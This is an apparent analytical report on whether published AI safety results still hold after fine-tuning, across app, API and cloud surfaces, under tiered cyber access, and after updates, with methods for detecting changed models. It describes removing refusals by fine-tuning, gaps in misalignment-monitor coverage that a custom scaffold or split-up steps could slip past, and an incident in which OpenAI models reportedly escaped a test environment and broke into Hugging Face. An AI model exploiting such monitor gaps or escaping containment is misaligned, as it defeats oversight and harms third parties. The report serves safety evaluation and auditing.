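The best-known warning about fine-tuning is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and the model then followed nearly any harmful instruction. Common, harmless training data also weakened its safety, though less, which shows that a customer can damage refusals without meaning to. The tests used an old model and the 2023 service, so they don't measure the risk on a current service.

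This can happen because fine-tuning rewards the model only for matching the customer's examples. If every example is a prompt followed by a helpful answer, the training never rewards the model for continuing to refuse. It may then make the model more likely to comply in general, even when the examples are harmless.

Developers also reduce refusals deliberately for testing. OpenAI tested o3-mini for dangerous capabilities using versions it had post-trained to be helpful-only, and AISI and CAISI each received a version of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals. Results from these versions are the best available guide to what a customer's model could do if fine-tuning removed its refusals.

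System cards give less coverage to models that have learned something new from a customer's data. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI warned that further fine-tuning, among other methods, was "likely to elicit behaviors beyond what we observed". By GPT-5.5, it wrote only that this "could" happen. A chemistry company that trains a model on years of unpublished experiments might make it more capable in ways that no test of the original model could measure.

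Classifiers outside the model can still block harmful answers, but a fine-tuned model may produce more of them. Suppose, as before, that the original model answers 3% of harmful requests and the classifiers miss a tenth of those answers, so 0.3% of requests succeed. If fine-tuning raises the share it answers to 50% and the classifiers still miss a tenth, 5% succeed, about 17 times as many. The real increase could be smaller, because the fine-tuned model may now answer blunt requests that a classifier easily recognises. It could be larger if the safeguards include classifiers that read the model's activations, since fine-tuning can shift the patterns they rely on.

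A customer can check for accidental damage from fine-tuning by sending the same harmful requests to the model before and after. The test should also include jailbreaks, because plain requests may show no change, and harmless requests on sensitive subjects. It has to use the customer's own system prompt, because fine-tuning and a new prompt may each have little effect alone but a large effect together.

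## Do the app, the API and cloud partners apply the same safeguards?

The safeguards are not entirely the same. OpenAI scans every GPT-6 Astra conversation for dangerous help with biology, chemistry or hacking. But it monitors the model's own behavior differently in ChatGPT and the API, and its system card does not specify which protections apply on Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock.

The protections also depend on the user. With standard access, Astra completes 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that shows how an attacker could use a security flaw. For vetted security professionals, it completes 92%.

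### Why the protections differ

A developer has the most control in its own app, where it writes the system prompt, runs the classifiers and can look at an account's history. An API customer writes its own prompt, builds its own scaffold and deals with the end users. The developer may not be able to tell those users apart. When customers get the model through a cloud partner, the partner manages their accounts and may run the model on its own systems. How far the developer's safeguards protect users then depends on what the developer and the partner have arranged.

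Protections for teenagers may differ between the app and the API. OpenAI trained Astra to apply stricter limits to anyone "known or predicted to be under 18", and ChatGPT adds reminders to take a break and tools for parents. OpenAI ran its teen-safety tests with the under-18 protections in place. A tutoring company that uses the API may have pupils with no ChatGPT account, so the published scores would apply to those pupils only if OpenAI learned their ages some other way.

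It's also harder to act against misuse through the API. OpenAI can restrict or ban an account that repeatedly seeks dangerous help, but one API account may serve thousands of people. Customers can attach an identifier to their traffic so that OpenAI can identify the end user responsible. If they don't, OpenAI may have to choose between restricting the whole company and letting the misuse continue. OpenAI says its enforcement thresholds vary by surface, but it doesn't publish them.

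### How monitoring varies by interface

Astra's misalignment monitor looks for actions that go beyond what the user asked for, such as deleting files or sending private data elsewhere. It reads the model's chain of thought along with its actions. Developers can reach Astra through two OpenAI interfaces, the Responses API and the Chat Completions API, and the monitor covers only the first:

| | ChatGPT and Codex | Responses API | Chat Completions API | Azure and Bedrock |
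|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan for dangerous content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not specified |
| Misalignment monitor | Yes | Yes | No | Not specified |
| Response to a serious flag | Can pause or end the task; the user can sometimes review it and resume | Can end the task for good, but can't automatically stop some kinds of request | None from this monitor | Not specified |

OpenAI doesn't apply the monitor to Chat Completions because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there. This assumes that an agent acts only through official tool calls, but a customer could write software that reads Astra's ordinary replies and carries out any commands in them. Astra would then be acting as an agent in practice, without the monitor.

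The exception within the Responses API matters more for ordinary customers. It covers requests that use neither a stored chain of thought nor a continuous connection. OpenAI still monitors these requests and can send the customer an alert, but it can't join them into one record or automatically pause the conversation. Copying a customer list, compressing the file and uploading it may each look harmless, so a monitor that can't connect the steps is more likely to miss a theft.

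OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether its monitoring covers cloud customers. OpenAI says in its safety overview that monitoring covers all tool use in "our external deployment of Astra". That could include Azure and Bedrock, which the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists as places to get the model. But the detailed description in the card names only Codex, ChatGPT and the Responses API. A company that buys Astra through Azure or Bedrock should ask who runs the monitor and who receives its alerts before relying on the card.

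Limits on data retention can also weaken safeguards. Eligible API customers can use Astra with zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep their content. The monitor still works, but when it stops a task, OpenAI can't always explain why in detail. Zero data retention probably also makes slow misuse harder to detect. OpenAI's threat model includes attackers who spread individually acceptable steps across several sessions, accounts and products, and that pattern is hard to find without records. OpenAI is testing a system called Private Safety Processing, meant to strengthen monitoring while preserving privacy.

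Anthropic's defaults also differ between its apps and its API. When a request is flagged, the apps fall back to an older model by default, while the API stops the request. The API default is less convenient but not necessarily less safe.

### Agents built outside the developer's app

Besides the confirmation policy, OpenAI normally gives users of Codex and ChatGPT Work (its product for longer office tasks) auto-review, which checks an agent's proposed actions and can deny them. Developers who build agents on the API get the model without either protection.

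OpenAI measured the effect of auto-review on computer tasks that it had chosen to provoke misbehaviour:

| Harmful or unintended outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without auto-review | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| With auto-review | 4.3% | 1.8% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was about five times as high without auto-review, so an API customer who read only the second row would badly underestimate how much checking their own agent needs. For Astra, the difference was small, as it was with the confirmation policy.

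Even within OpenAI's own products, one name can cover more than one version of a model. In a footnote to the launch announcement, OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 Sol scores are for the version in the API, Codex and ChatGPT Work. It says the version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations is "slightly different", but doesn't explain how. It also warns that it ran its tests in a research environment or through the API, where prompts and tools may differ from those in ChatGPT.

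The same model can also appear under different names. Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* explains that the model appears in regular ChatGPT as "GPT-6 Pro". Plus subscribers get it as Astra, but only in Work and Codex. OpenAI also promises some subscribers a variant called "GPT-6 Astra Pro", so users who see GPT-6 Pro in the menu may wonder whether it is the standard Astra in the system card or the variant that uses more computation.

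### What Daybreak changes

OpenAI gives some customers weaker cybersecurity restrictions through a programme called Daybreak. ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* reports that OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers in August 2026. Daybreak Blue gives a wider group of organisations access to general models for work such as incident response and malware analysis. Daybreak Red offers specialised security models for finding and confirming flaws, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

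The difference in the Blue tier lies mainly outside the weights. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes it as GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. For Astra, OpenAI planned to give advanced cybersecurity access to a group of testers first and then extend it through Daybreak Blue. In the system card, OpenAI compares how often each model completes requests with standard access and with Blue:

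| Share of requests completed | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Blue also raises the completion rate for vulnerability discovery, analysis and patching to 100% for both models. A claim that Astra refuses to write exploits is therefore roughly right for the public but wrong for Blue customers. These are OpenAI's own figures, and The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) that nobody had independently reproduced any of the launch results when the model came out.

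Blue hardly loosens the restrictions on another test, which covers a wider range of advanced hacking requests. Even with Blue, Astra fully completes only 3.5% of them. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives OpenAI's earlier figures for the same measure, which were 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol with standard access, 2.0% with Blue and 95% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Blue permits particular kinds of defensive work and still blocks most other requests, which is why it can seem to remove nearly every restriction on the exploit test and almost none on this one.

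Daybreak Red customers get a different model, so a general model's system card is a poor guide to what they have. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6-Cyber, it planned to publish that model's system card later, according to The Next Web. The most permissive model also isn't always the most capable. In OpenAI's tests of turning browser flaws into full exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access beat the specialised model when agents had 300 turns, and the gap narrowed when they had 600. The order changed with the next generation. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse.

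OpenAI also places higher-risk accounts in a tier below standard access, where a stricter refusal boundary rules out most dual-use hacking requests that it would normally allow. If OpenAI measured Astra's published rates of unnecessary refusal at the standard boundary, a researcher flagged by mistake would find Astra much less helpful than those rates suggest.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic gives its tiers different product names. Claude Fable and the more permissive Claude Mythos share an underlying model, so a test of that model with the safeguards off is evidence about both products, but results for Fable's classifiers apply only to Fable.

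Separate names make that boundary easier to see than at OpenAI, where the public and Daybreak Blue customers both use something called "Astra". But someone reading a result headed "Fable and Mythos" still needs to know which safeguards were on.

Governments have also treated the products differently. The Next Web reports that after the US restricted Fable 5, about 100 security researchers signed an open letter arguing that the ban deprived defenders of the best models without removing any real risk. Washington later allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a vetted group of defenders. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the Pentagon affirmed its own ban on Mythos on the day OpenAI released Astra. Two customers of the same company may therefore get different safeguards for legal as well as technical reasons.

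*OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the analyst firm Futurum Group, claims that Google also restricts the most cyber-capable configurations of Gemini 3.8 Flash to a separate tier. If so, Google's customers also need to ask whether any published refusal rate applies to the tier they use.

### Is it reasonable to give some users weaker safeguards?

The best argument for tiers is that defenders need to do many of the same things as attackers. To find out whether a flaw is serious, a security team often has to write an exploit for it. If the public model refuses, the team loses a useful tool, while a criminal can download an open-weight model and remove its guardrails. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told ITPro that the responders could not use frontier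 models during the incident, and that Daybreak Blue closes this gap.

OpenAI also said that GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and that the software's owners had patched all the flaws it reported. Accounts of its work on the Linux kernel differ. According to The Vanguard USA, CyberScoop reported exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, while TechCrunch reported patches for 948 potential issues, at a cost of $1.2 million. TechCrunch's figures work out to about $1,270 per issue, which is cheap if most of the issues were real.

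Vetting is meant to keep these abilities away from attackers. Daybreak requires identity checks, legal attestations and limits on approved uses, and from September 2026 individual accounts also need a hardware security key. The key matters because anyone who steals a trusted account also gets its looser safeguards. Some researchers think OpenAI is still too cautious and complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use modified open models.

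A harder problem is that vetting checks the customer, but the model can also cause harm by itself. OpenAI warns in a statement quoted by The Next Web that reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". The Hugging Face incident illustrates the risk from misalignment. OpenAI believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. Confirming that a customer is an honest security engineer with a hardware key doesn't stop an agent from attacking the wrong target, so a permissive tier needs at least as much monitoring of the model as the public one. OpenAI says Daybreak doesn't remove monitoring, and it has added more frequent check-ins for high-risk requests to GPT-6 Cyber.

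Tiered access is therefore defensible, provided that the developer tests each tier as its customers will use it. Results for Astra already describe several different groups:

| Result for GPT-6 Astra | Conditions | Whom it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Turned 42.4% of known flaws in one benchmark into working attacks | No production safeguards | Anyone who gets past the safeguards |
| Completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits | Standard access | Most users |
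| Completed 92% of the same requests | Daybreak Blue | Vetted defenders |
| Caused unintended outcomes in 2.4% of difficult computer tasks | No auto-review | API customers with no equivalent check |
| Caused them in 1.8% | Auto-review on | Codex and ChatGPT Work users who keep it on |

A reader can place a result in such a table only if the card states the access tier, the surface and the safeguards that were running. The card should also state whether customers can switch those safeguards off and whether cloud partners apply them. OpenAI's exploit figures are easy to interpret because it gives the tier. In another sentence or two, it could tell Azure and Bedrock customers whether the same figures apply there.

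## How can outsiders tell that a deployed model has changed?

Outsiders can detect many changes to a deployed model, some of them for pennies a year. But the most sensitive tests show only that something has changed, and finding out whether the model has become less safe can take thousands of prompts. For closed models, outsiders have no public weights to compare the service with. Providers could prove cryptographically which weights produced an answer, but producing the proof still takes dozens of times as much computing as producing the answer.

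### Repeating the same prompts

The simplest method is to send the same harmful requests to a service at intervals and count the unsafe answers. The 2023 study of GPT-4's drift did this with sensitive questions. Unlike the more sophisticated methods, this method directly measures the behaviour that a safety claim describes.

The difficulty is that unsafe answers are usually rare. The number of prompts a tester needs, both before and after a suspected change, is roughly:

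*n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of unsafe answers before and after. Setting *a* to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and setting *b* to 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. For a rise from 1% to 2%:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300*

The same formula gives very different numbers for other changes:

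| Rise in unsafe answers | Prompts needed before and again after |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% to 5% | 280 |
| 10% to 20% | 200 |

The prompts have to be different from one another. Ten answers to each of 230 prompts provide less information than one answer to each of 2,300, because a model tends to fail on the same prompts again. Using the same set before and after an update can reduce the number of prompts needed. If the update adds failures on 1% of the prompts and fixes none, about 800 are enough. Reusing the set doesn't reduce the number when failures are mostly random.

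A tester who repeats the comparison every week should expect two or three false alarms a year, even if the model never changes. The settings and the grader have to stay the same, or the tester may mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

Frequent testing gets expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a project that ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day. The project stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

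Fixed prompts also work badly against a provider that wants to hide a change. Cai, Shi and colleagues point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that a provider could recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the model it advertises. Testers therefore need to keep some prompts private.

Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that models could often name their family or developer, but that direct questions about their size or precision succeeded less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Llama usually made them give the wrong name.

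### Comparing an API with reference weights

A test can manage with far fewer prompts if it uses the whole text of each answer instead of a single verdict of safe or unsafe. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for open-weight models. Their main version works like this:

1. Choose 25 short extracts from Wikipedia and ask the model to continue each one for up to 50 tokens.
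2. Collect 250 answers from the reference weights and 250 from the API, about ten per prompt, at the same temperature.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and measure how often they have the same character in the same position.
4. Calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is a distance between the two sets of answers.
5. Draw both sets from the reference weights many times and recalculate, to see how often chance alone produces an MMD that large.

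The statistic in the fourth step is:

*MMD = average match within the reference set + average match within the API set − 2 × average match between the sets*

Suppose two answers from the reference model match at 10% of positions on average, two from the API at 12%, and one from each at 9.5%. The MMD is then 0.10 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.095, or 0.03. If the API were running the reference model, all three averages would be about the same and the MMD would be close to zero.

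In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against several kinds of quantization and a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It could also detect that a model had been fine-tuned on computer code using only the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles, so the prompts don't have to match the subject of the change.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider) that served four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven did not match Meta's published weights at either full or 16-bit precision: all four from Perplexity, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. None of the endpoints from Anyscale, Azure, Deepinfra or Together were among the eleven. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together, and states that no provider saw the results before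 publication. Each audit cost less than $1, so others could easily repeat it.

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. This doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model, because the version's answers to a given prompt were unusually similar to one another, and different sampling settings could also cause that.

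A difference in text may not mean a difference in quality, let alone safety. On programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. A tester could make the comparison more relevant to safety by using harmful requests as prompts, but would still have to read the answers to see which set was worse.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that the model hasn't changed. Cai and colleagues found that for smaller models, the test detected quantized copies less than 20% of the time, and often at a rate close to the 5% expected from false alarms alone. Detection is even harder if the provider sends only some requests to the substitute. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style could tell original from quantized versions only about 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

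### Honest changes and closed models

*API-TAIL* (2026) argues that comparing a service with a single reference installation mistakes the provider's undocumented choices of settings and software for substitution of a different model. Its own method doesn't assume that the provider applies the requested settings. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and calculates the probability it assigns to each token of the returned text. This requires only text from the provider, but the auditor must have the advertised model's weights.

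*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how well another audit distinguishes substitution from changes of settings:

| What had changed | Estimated share of answers from another model | How often the audit raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly different temperature | 4% | 8% |
| Much higher temperature | 11% | 30% |
| Temperature of zero | 30% | 60% |
| Reasoning effort, between minimum and high | 14% | 61% |
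| A different base model for every answer | 53% | 78% |

The audit is mostly insensitive to small temperature changes, as its designers intended, but it flagged a change in reasoning effort almost as often as a different model. An auditor looking for fraud would count that as a false alarm, but it may be useful to someone relying on a safety claim, because reasoning effort affects both capability and behaviour.

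Closed models need a different reference, such as the developer's own API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used this reference to check "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to closed models. It applied the equality test to three of them and found that one reseller's versions of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 gave answers statistically distinguishable from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. This comparison can expose a dishonest reseller, but it can't detect a change that OpenAI makes to its own service.

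Outsiders can detect a change by comparing a service's current answers with answers saved from an earlier date. This shows whether the service has changed since then, but not whether the launch version matched the one in the system card. Outside evaluators with early access are better placed to check that, because they could save a few hundred ordinary answers from the checkpoint they tested and compare them with the public product's answers on launch day. A difference might come from the system prompt or settings rather than the model, but it would give the evaluators a specific question to put to the developer.

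Auditors of reasoning models often have less evidence, because providers may show only a summary of the model's reasoning. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to identify the model from those summaries alone. It also warns that methods based only on a model's outputs or style are often not robust against realistic model substitution.

### Tracking token probabilities

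Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text, usually as logarithms called logprobs. If an update lowers a token's probability from 62% to 58%, the model will usually still output it, so the text may stay the same even though the logprob changes.

Chauvin and colleagues use this to monitor APIs with the single letter "x" as the prompt and a single token as the answer. They send it repeatedly and average each token's logprob, because batching and differences between chips make the values fluctuate. They then compare two periods:

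*S = average, over all tokens, of |mean logprob before − mean logprob after|*

Shuffling the requests between the two periods shows how large *S* would be by chance. To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models, by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. They then calculated how often each method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where guessing would give 50%:

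| Method | Changed model scored higher | Yearly cost of hourly monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 67.0% | $146 |

The logprob method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was worse at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute and changes the weights much less.

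The researchers then monitored 189 real endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They had no independent record of changes, so they counted only very large shifts. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply to questions about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one change, on a Chutes endpoint, was probably harmless. The probabilities stayed the same while the text of the tokens changed, which suggests a cosmetic change in how the software converts tokens to text.

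Tests that sent the letter "x" as a prompt found no changes in 19 OpenAI endpoints. This doesn't rule out changes in safeguards, because that prompt is unlikely to trigger a classifier. GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion rose in September 2025, and this method could miss such a change if a classifier caused it. The method is best used as a cheap way to decide when to repeat a proper safety test.

The method also requires providers to return logprobs. Only 164 of the 710 working endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues tried on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. Cai and colleagues reported that in March 2025, OpenAI's API could return logprobs for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic's returned none. Providers have a security reason to limit logprobs, because researchers have used them to work out parts of closed models. After one such demonstration, several providers removed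 or restricted a related feature that let users adjust token probabilities.

In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. At the prices in the study, this would raise the cost of hourly monitoring from $0.14 a year to about $1.70. Removing logprobs is a much bigger obstacle, because auditors then have to go back to comparing text. A provider could also recognise auditors' one-letter requests and answer them with the old model.

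### Attestation by secure hardware

To help outsiders verify which model it is running, a provider can use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that isolates programs and encrypts their memory. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software and weights it loaded.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a way to run safety tests in a protected computing environment. The developer and auditor load the model, the test software and the questions into this environment, which runs the benchmark, signs the result and publishes it in a public registry. Users can then check that the model answering them is the one that passed. The auditor doesn't need to see the model's weights, nor the developer the questions. The paper includes a prototype built with Llama 3.1.

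Hardware attestation is the most direct link between a published result and a deployed model, and hardware protection slows a model down much less than cryptographic proof does. But users have to trust the chip's security and its manufacturer, and the provider has to offer attestations to the public. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research on related tools, but their stated purpose is to protect model weights and users' data.

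### Cryptographic proof

Cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a fingerprint that commits it to a particular set of weights. With each answer, it can supply a proof that those weights produced the answer from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof against the fingerprint without seeing the weights.

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that handles the largest model so far among the systems compared here. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents another new system and compares the two with zkLLM, from 2024:

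| System | Largest model tested | Proving time on one GPU | Size of a proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | About 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | 223 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 19 MB | Yes |

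The times come from different chips, so they don't measure the methods alone, but progress has been fast. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model used to test FlashProve. Attestable, a start-up, claims to prove 53 to 77 tokens per second with another model, but it hasn't published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its benchmarks alpha results.

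Sable's proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices and takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the answer. FlashProve's overhead is higher, at about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving software, or 94 times at the heaviest load, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Checking a FlashProve proof takes about 17 seconds on a 24-thread processor.

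Spot checks could reduce the computing needed for proofs. The provider would record all its answers, and an auditor would pick one in 1,000 at random for the provider to prove came from the claimed model. Even if each proof took 94 times as much computing as a normal answer, this would add less than 10% to the provider's total computing. If the provider had used another model for 1% of requests, 1,000 such checks would almost certainly include at least one of those requests.

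The bigger obstacle is that these systems don't prove the calculation that commercial services normally run. Rounding can vary between chips, so Sable and FlashProve use a version of the model with exact integer arithmetic. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 answers from conventional serving matched the integer model's top choice at every token. FlashProve also has a check that allows some deviations, but it gives a narrower assurance.

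A service could run the integer version for everybody, but that version would need its own safety tests. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. It scored 81.8% on a general knowledge test, and the original scored 83.2%. He didn't report refusal rates, and experiments show that a quantized model can be similar in quality to the original but differ in its refusals.

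FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far fewer than a long conversation needs, and doesn't cover random sampling. Sable handles 16,384 tokens and covers sampling, but its proofs gradually reveal the model's weights. About 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a closed model, so Sable suits only open-weight models for now.

Researchers are trying to relax these restrictions in several ways:

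- Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, claims to prove answers from unmodified commercial serving software, including random sampling and hidden prompts. But one proof for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and part of the argument that it keeps the weights secret remains open.
- *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks a sampled path through the calculation instead of all of it. Committing to a full run took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a complete zkLLM proof of Llama 2 7B. The price is weaker assurance, since a small alteration may fall outside the sample.
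- Activation-DiFR has the provider send compact fingerprints of the model's internal activations. MATS, a research training programme, reports that it detects 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from two output tokens.

A proof that the weights are unchanged also provides little evidence about the rest of the deployed system. The provider could switch off a classifier without invalidating the proof. Hardware attestation could cover the classifier too, if the classifier ran inside the protected environment and the signed statement included it.

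To connect a proof to a safety result, users also need the fingerprint of the model that evaluators tested. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a verification workshop, calls this a promising use because it would show whether third-party results still apply to the running model. But developers would have to publish a fingerprint for every model they release. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* also reports that Anthropic has not announced plans to use the system in its own products.

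## When must a developer test a changed model again?

Usually, a developer must retest when it decides that a change matters. OpenAI's policy on severe risks calls for new tests if an update could plausibly make a model dangerous in a way that existing safeguards don't cover, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself. California's and the European Union's rules for changed models also depend heavily on the developer's view of how much has changed. None of these rules clearly requires a developer to repeat its safety tests after a personality update, a new system prompt or a switch to lower-precision serving.

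### Which updates OpenAI's policy covers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks. This internal OpenAI document lists the ways a model could cause severe harm and the protections against each.

This condition exempts many updates to models that OpenAI already treats as dangerous. A model rated High in biology could become considerably more capable in that area without requiring new tests, if it had no plausible chance of reaching Critical. GPT-6 Astra is already at Critical, the top level, in cybersecurity, so no later version of it can cross a higher threshold there.

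OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the policy covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally
- any agent that substantially extends what AI systems can do, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, if its earlier reports no longer reasonably apply
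- an incremental update or distilled model with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability

The rule on incremental updates is partly circular, because OpenAI has to measure a model's capability to find out whether that capability has risen unexpectedly. The rule works only if every update gets some kind of test, and the framework doesn't specify one. General tests of mathematics and coding, like those OpenAI ran on GPT-4o updates, would probably reveal a broad gain in ability but could miss one confined to virology.

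A developer's expectations can also be wrong. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A decision to skip a retest relies on the same kind of forecast about what a model can do.

Small updates can also add up. Suppose a model scores 60% on a dangerous-capability test with a threshold of 80%, and each update adds 4 points. No update looks like a significant change from the previous version, but the fifth brings the score to the threshold. OpenAI could avoid this problem by comparing each update with the last version it fully assessed, but the framework doesn't specify which version to use as the baseline.

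Even when an update is covered, the retest may be limited. OpenAI first runs automated tests with thresholds set in advance, which it calls scalable evaluations. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the results and can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study. The committee also decides whether the framework applies in unclear cases. It makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision and can act without the committee.

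The framework's lenient presumption about distilled, fine-tuned and quantized versions covers only models below High. It therefore seems to be of little use for OpenAI's recent models, which the company treats as High in biology. For versions derived from those models, OpenAI would have to rely on its existing Safeguards Report or show that the new version has no plausible chance of reaching Critical.

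A model may also need new tests when it hasn't changed. OpenAI says it watches for better ways of drawing out a model's abilities and reassesses its evaluations "as needed". A new scaffold from another company could make an old capability result out of date, but OpenAI's framework sets no deadline for checking.

### Has OpenAI published its promised revision?

OpenAI does not appear to have released its planned update to the Preparedness Framework as of mid-November 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards for training and deployment together, but gave no date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way and that most of the existing document dated back to 2023.

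Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity under the existing framework. In April 2025, the company had written that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI has since changed some of its practices. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, sets out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. The company was still working on a framework to codify the guidelines. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review when a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another when it moves from there to public release.

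These reviews could catch more updates than the April 2025 rule. A newly post-trained checkpoint presumably begins in research, so it should go through both reviews before users get it, whatever OpenAI expects of its capabilities. But giving an already public model a new system prompt or serving it at lower precision doesn't move it to another stage.

OpenAI has also adopted one requirement that doesn't depend on how much a model has changed. Since the summer, it has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as Sol. A rule like this is much easier to apply to an updated model because staff don't have to decide whether the update was significant.

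### What the law adds

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no threshold for a substantial modification, but it requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a change qualifies.

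OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, summarises how the company follows the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The document never uses the phrase "substantially modified". Its closest passages describe when OpenAI will update a safety report under EU rules and when it may run lighter tests.

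In the EU, guidelines from the European Commission treat later training by the same company as part of the original model's life. An update therefore doesn't usually create a new model that needs its own report, and the main legal question is whether the old report still holds. OpenAI says it will carry out a new risk assessment and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. It gives three examples:

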